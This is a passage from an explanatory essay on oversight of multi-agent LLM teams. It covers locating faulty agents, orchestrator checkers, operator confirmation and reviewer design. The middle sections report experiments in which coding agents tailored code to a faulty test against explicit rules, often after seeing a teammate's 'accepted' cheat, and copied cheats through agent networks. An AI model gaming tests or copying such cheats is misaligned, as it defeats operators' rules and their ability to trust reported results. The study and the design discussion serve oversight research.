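REPA also helps find the faulty agent. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, REPA identified the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking agents by how much they had changed. An operator with 20 agents could use it to decide which one to check first. But REPA needs a correct run for comparison, and there won't be one if the orchestrator has misread the order every time.

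In the study, a false fact in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16–27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2–4 points when the same kind of error was in only one agent's input. A misread order that the orchestrator copies into every prompt is an error in the shared input.

### Agents that learn from each other what is allowed

Agents also learn from each other what they can get away with, even when the operator has explicitly forbidden it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. Each problem included one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass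 the faulty test, for example by returning the exact answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In a team whose shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", it cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. A program assigned the labels, marking code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

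The label had a large effect. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid also tested single agents that hadn't seen a cheat. When told only that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

This looks a lot like preference inference. The agents had a written rule and some evidence of what the system actually accepted, and they gave more weight to the evidence. A new employee might do the same after seeing a colleague ignore a rule without consequences. But the acceptance resulted from a faulty test, so it wasn't evidence of what the person who wrote the rule wanted.

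Permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat marked "rejected". Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents a method that works. Even agents working alone cheated a little more often when they saw a working cheat as a piece of code with no stated source (12 of 60, compared with 4 without it).

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nobody marked anything as accepted. On the first problem, after Vaid planted a single cheater, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

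The models differed a great deal. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It's too early to attribute this difference to the company rather than to the model or the test, because another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

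The tasks were all programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. But they are relevant to approval fatigue. If an operator skims 200 requests an hour and approves a bad one, other agents that can see the approval may treat it as permission, even though she may think she has made only one mistake. Vaid's labels came from software, so we can only guess whether a person's approval has the same effect, though it would be surprising if the effect were weaker.

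Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had accepted. An operator should probably correct a bad example before anyone approves it, but a busy operator may not look until afterwards.

### What a central checker can catch

A central orchestrator that checks the workers' output catches many errors. In 8.3% of cases in the scaling study by Kim and colleagues, agents in centralised teams overlooked something the team had already established, compared with 24.1% in independent teams. They contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, compared with 16.8%. But a centralised team needed 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

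The checker compares each worker's output with its own understanding of the task. Suppose an orchestrator interprets "Clear aisle 7" correctly 80% of the time and sends 20 robots to the destination it chose. Each robot goes to the other destination by mistake 10% of the time. A perfect checker would turn every such robot around.

| | Orchestrator is right (80%) | Orchestrator is wrong (20%) | Average |
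|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 120 | −520 | −8 |
| Orchestrator checks the robots | 200 | −600 | 40 |
| Operator confirms the destination, no checker | 119 | 119 | 119 |
| Both | 199 | 199 | 199 |

The checker raises the average by 48 units. But when the orchestrator has misread the order, checking makes the result worse, because it redirects the two robots that had gone to the right place by accident. The last two rows assume that the operator takes 15 seconds to confirm or correct the destination, which loses 1 unit elsewhere. This confirmation raises the average more than the checker does, and using both raises it further.

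If the operator is too busy even for that, a separate reviewer could check the orchestrator's reading. The reviewer needs the operator's original words, because a reviewer that sees only the orchestrator's version will judge that the storage robots were right to go to storage, even if the orchestrator misread the order. It should also use a different model from the orchestrator, since a copy would probably share the misreading. In *PerspectiveGap*, orchestrating models left out necessary background even more often for reviewers than for workers, so a fixed program that forwards the order unchanged would be more dependable than having the orchestrator brief the reviewer.

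An operator may also need to decide where to use her most capable model. On a web-research benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse in all three model families. But the questions in that benchmark were fully specified. When an order is short, the orchestrator does most of the interpreting, and a weak one could give 20 excellent workers the wrong tasks.

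Rejecting bad work doesn't fully stop it from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Removing rejected work from the record might help, but Vaid hasn't tested this, and it would also keep other agents from seeing what to avoid.

A checker can also remove evidence the operator could have used. If 17 workers take the order to mean storage and three take it to mean the dock, an orchestrator trying to produce a consistent result will probably overrule the three. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classifies failures in conversations between agents, recommends preserving such disagreement and having a human review high-stakes cases. The orchestrator could hold the robots back and send the operator one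 pooled question that gives both readings. But if all 20 workers have received a prompt that already says "storage", there will be no disagreement to preserve.
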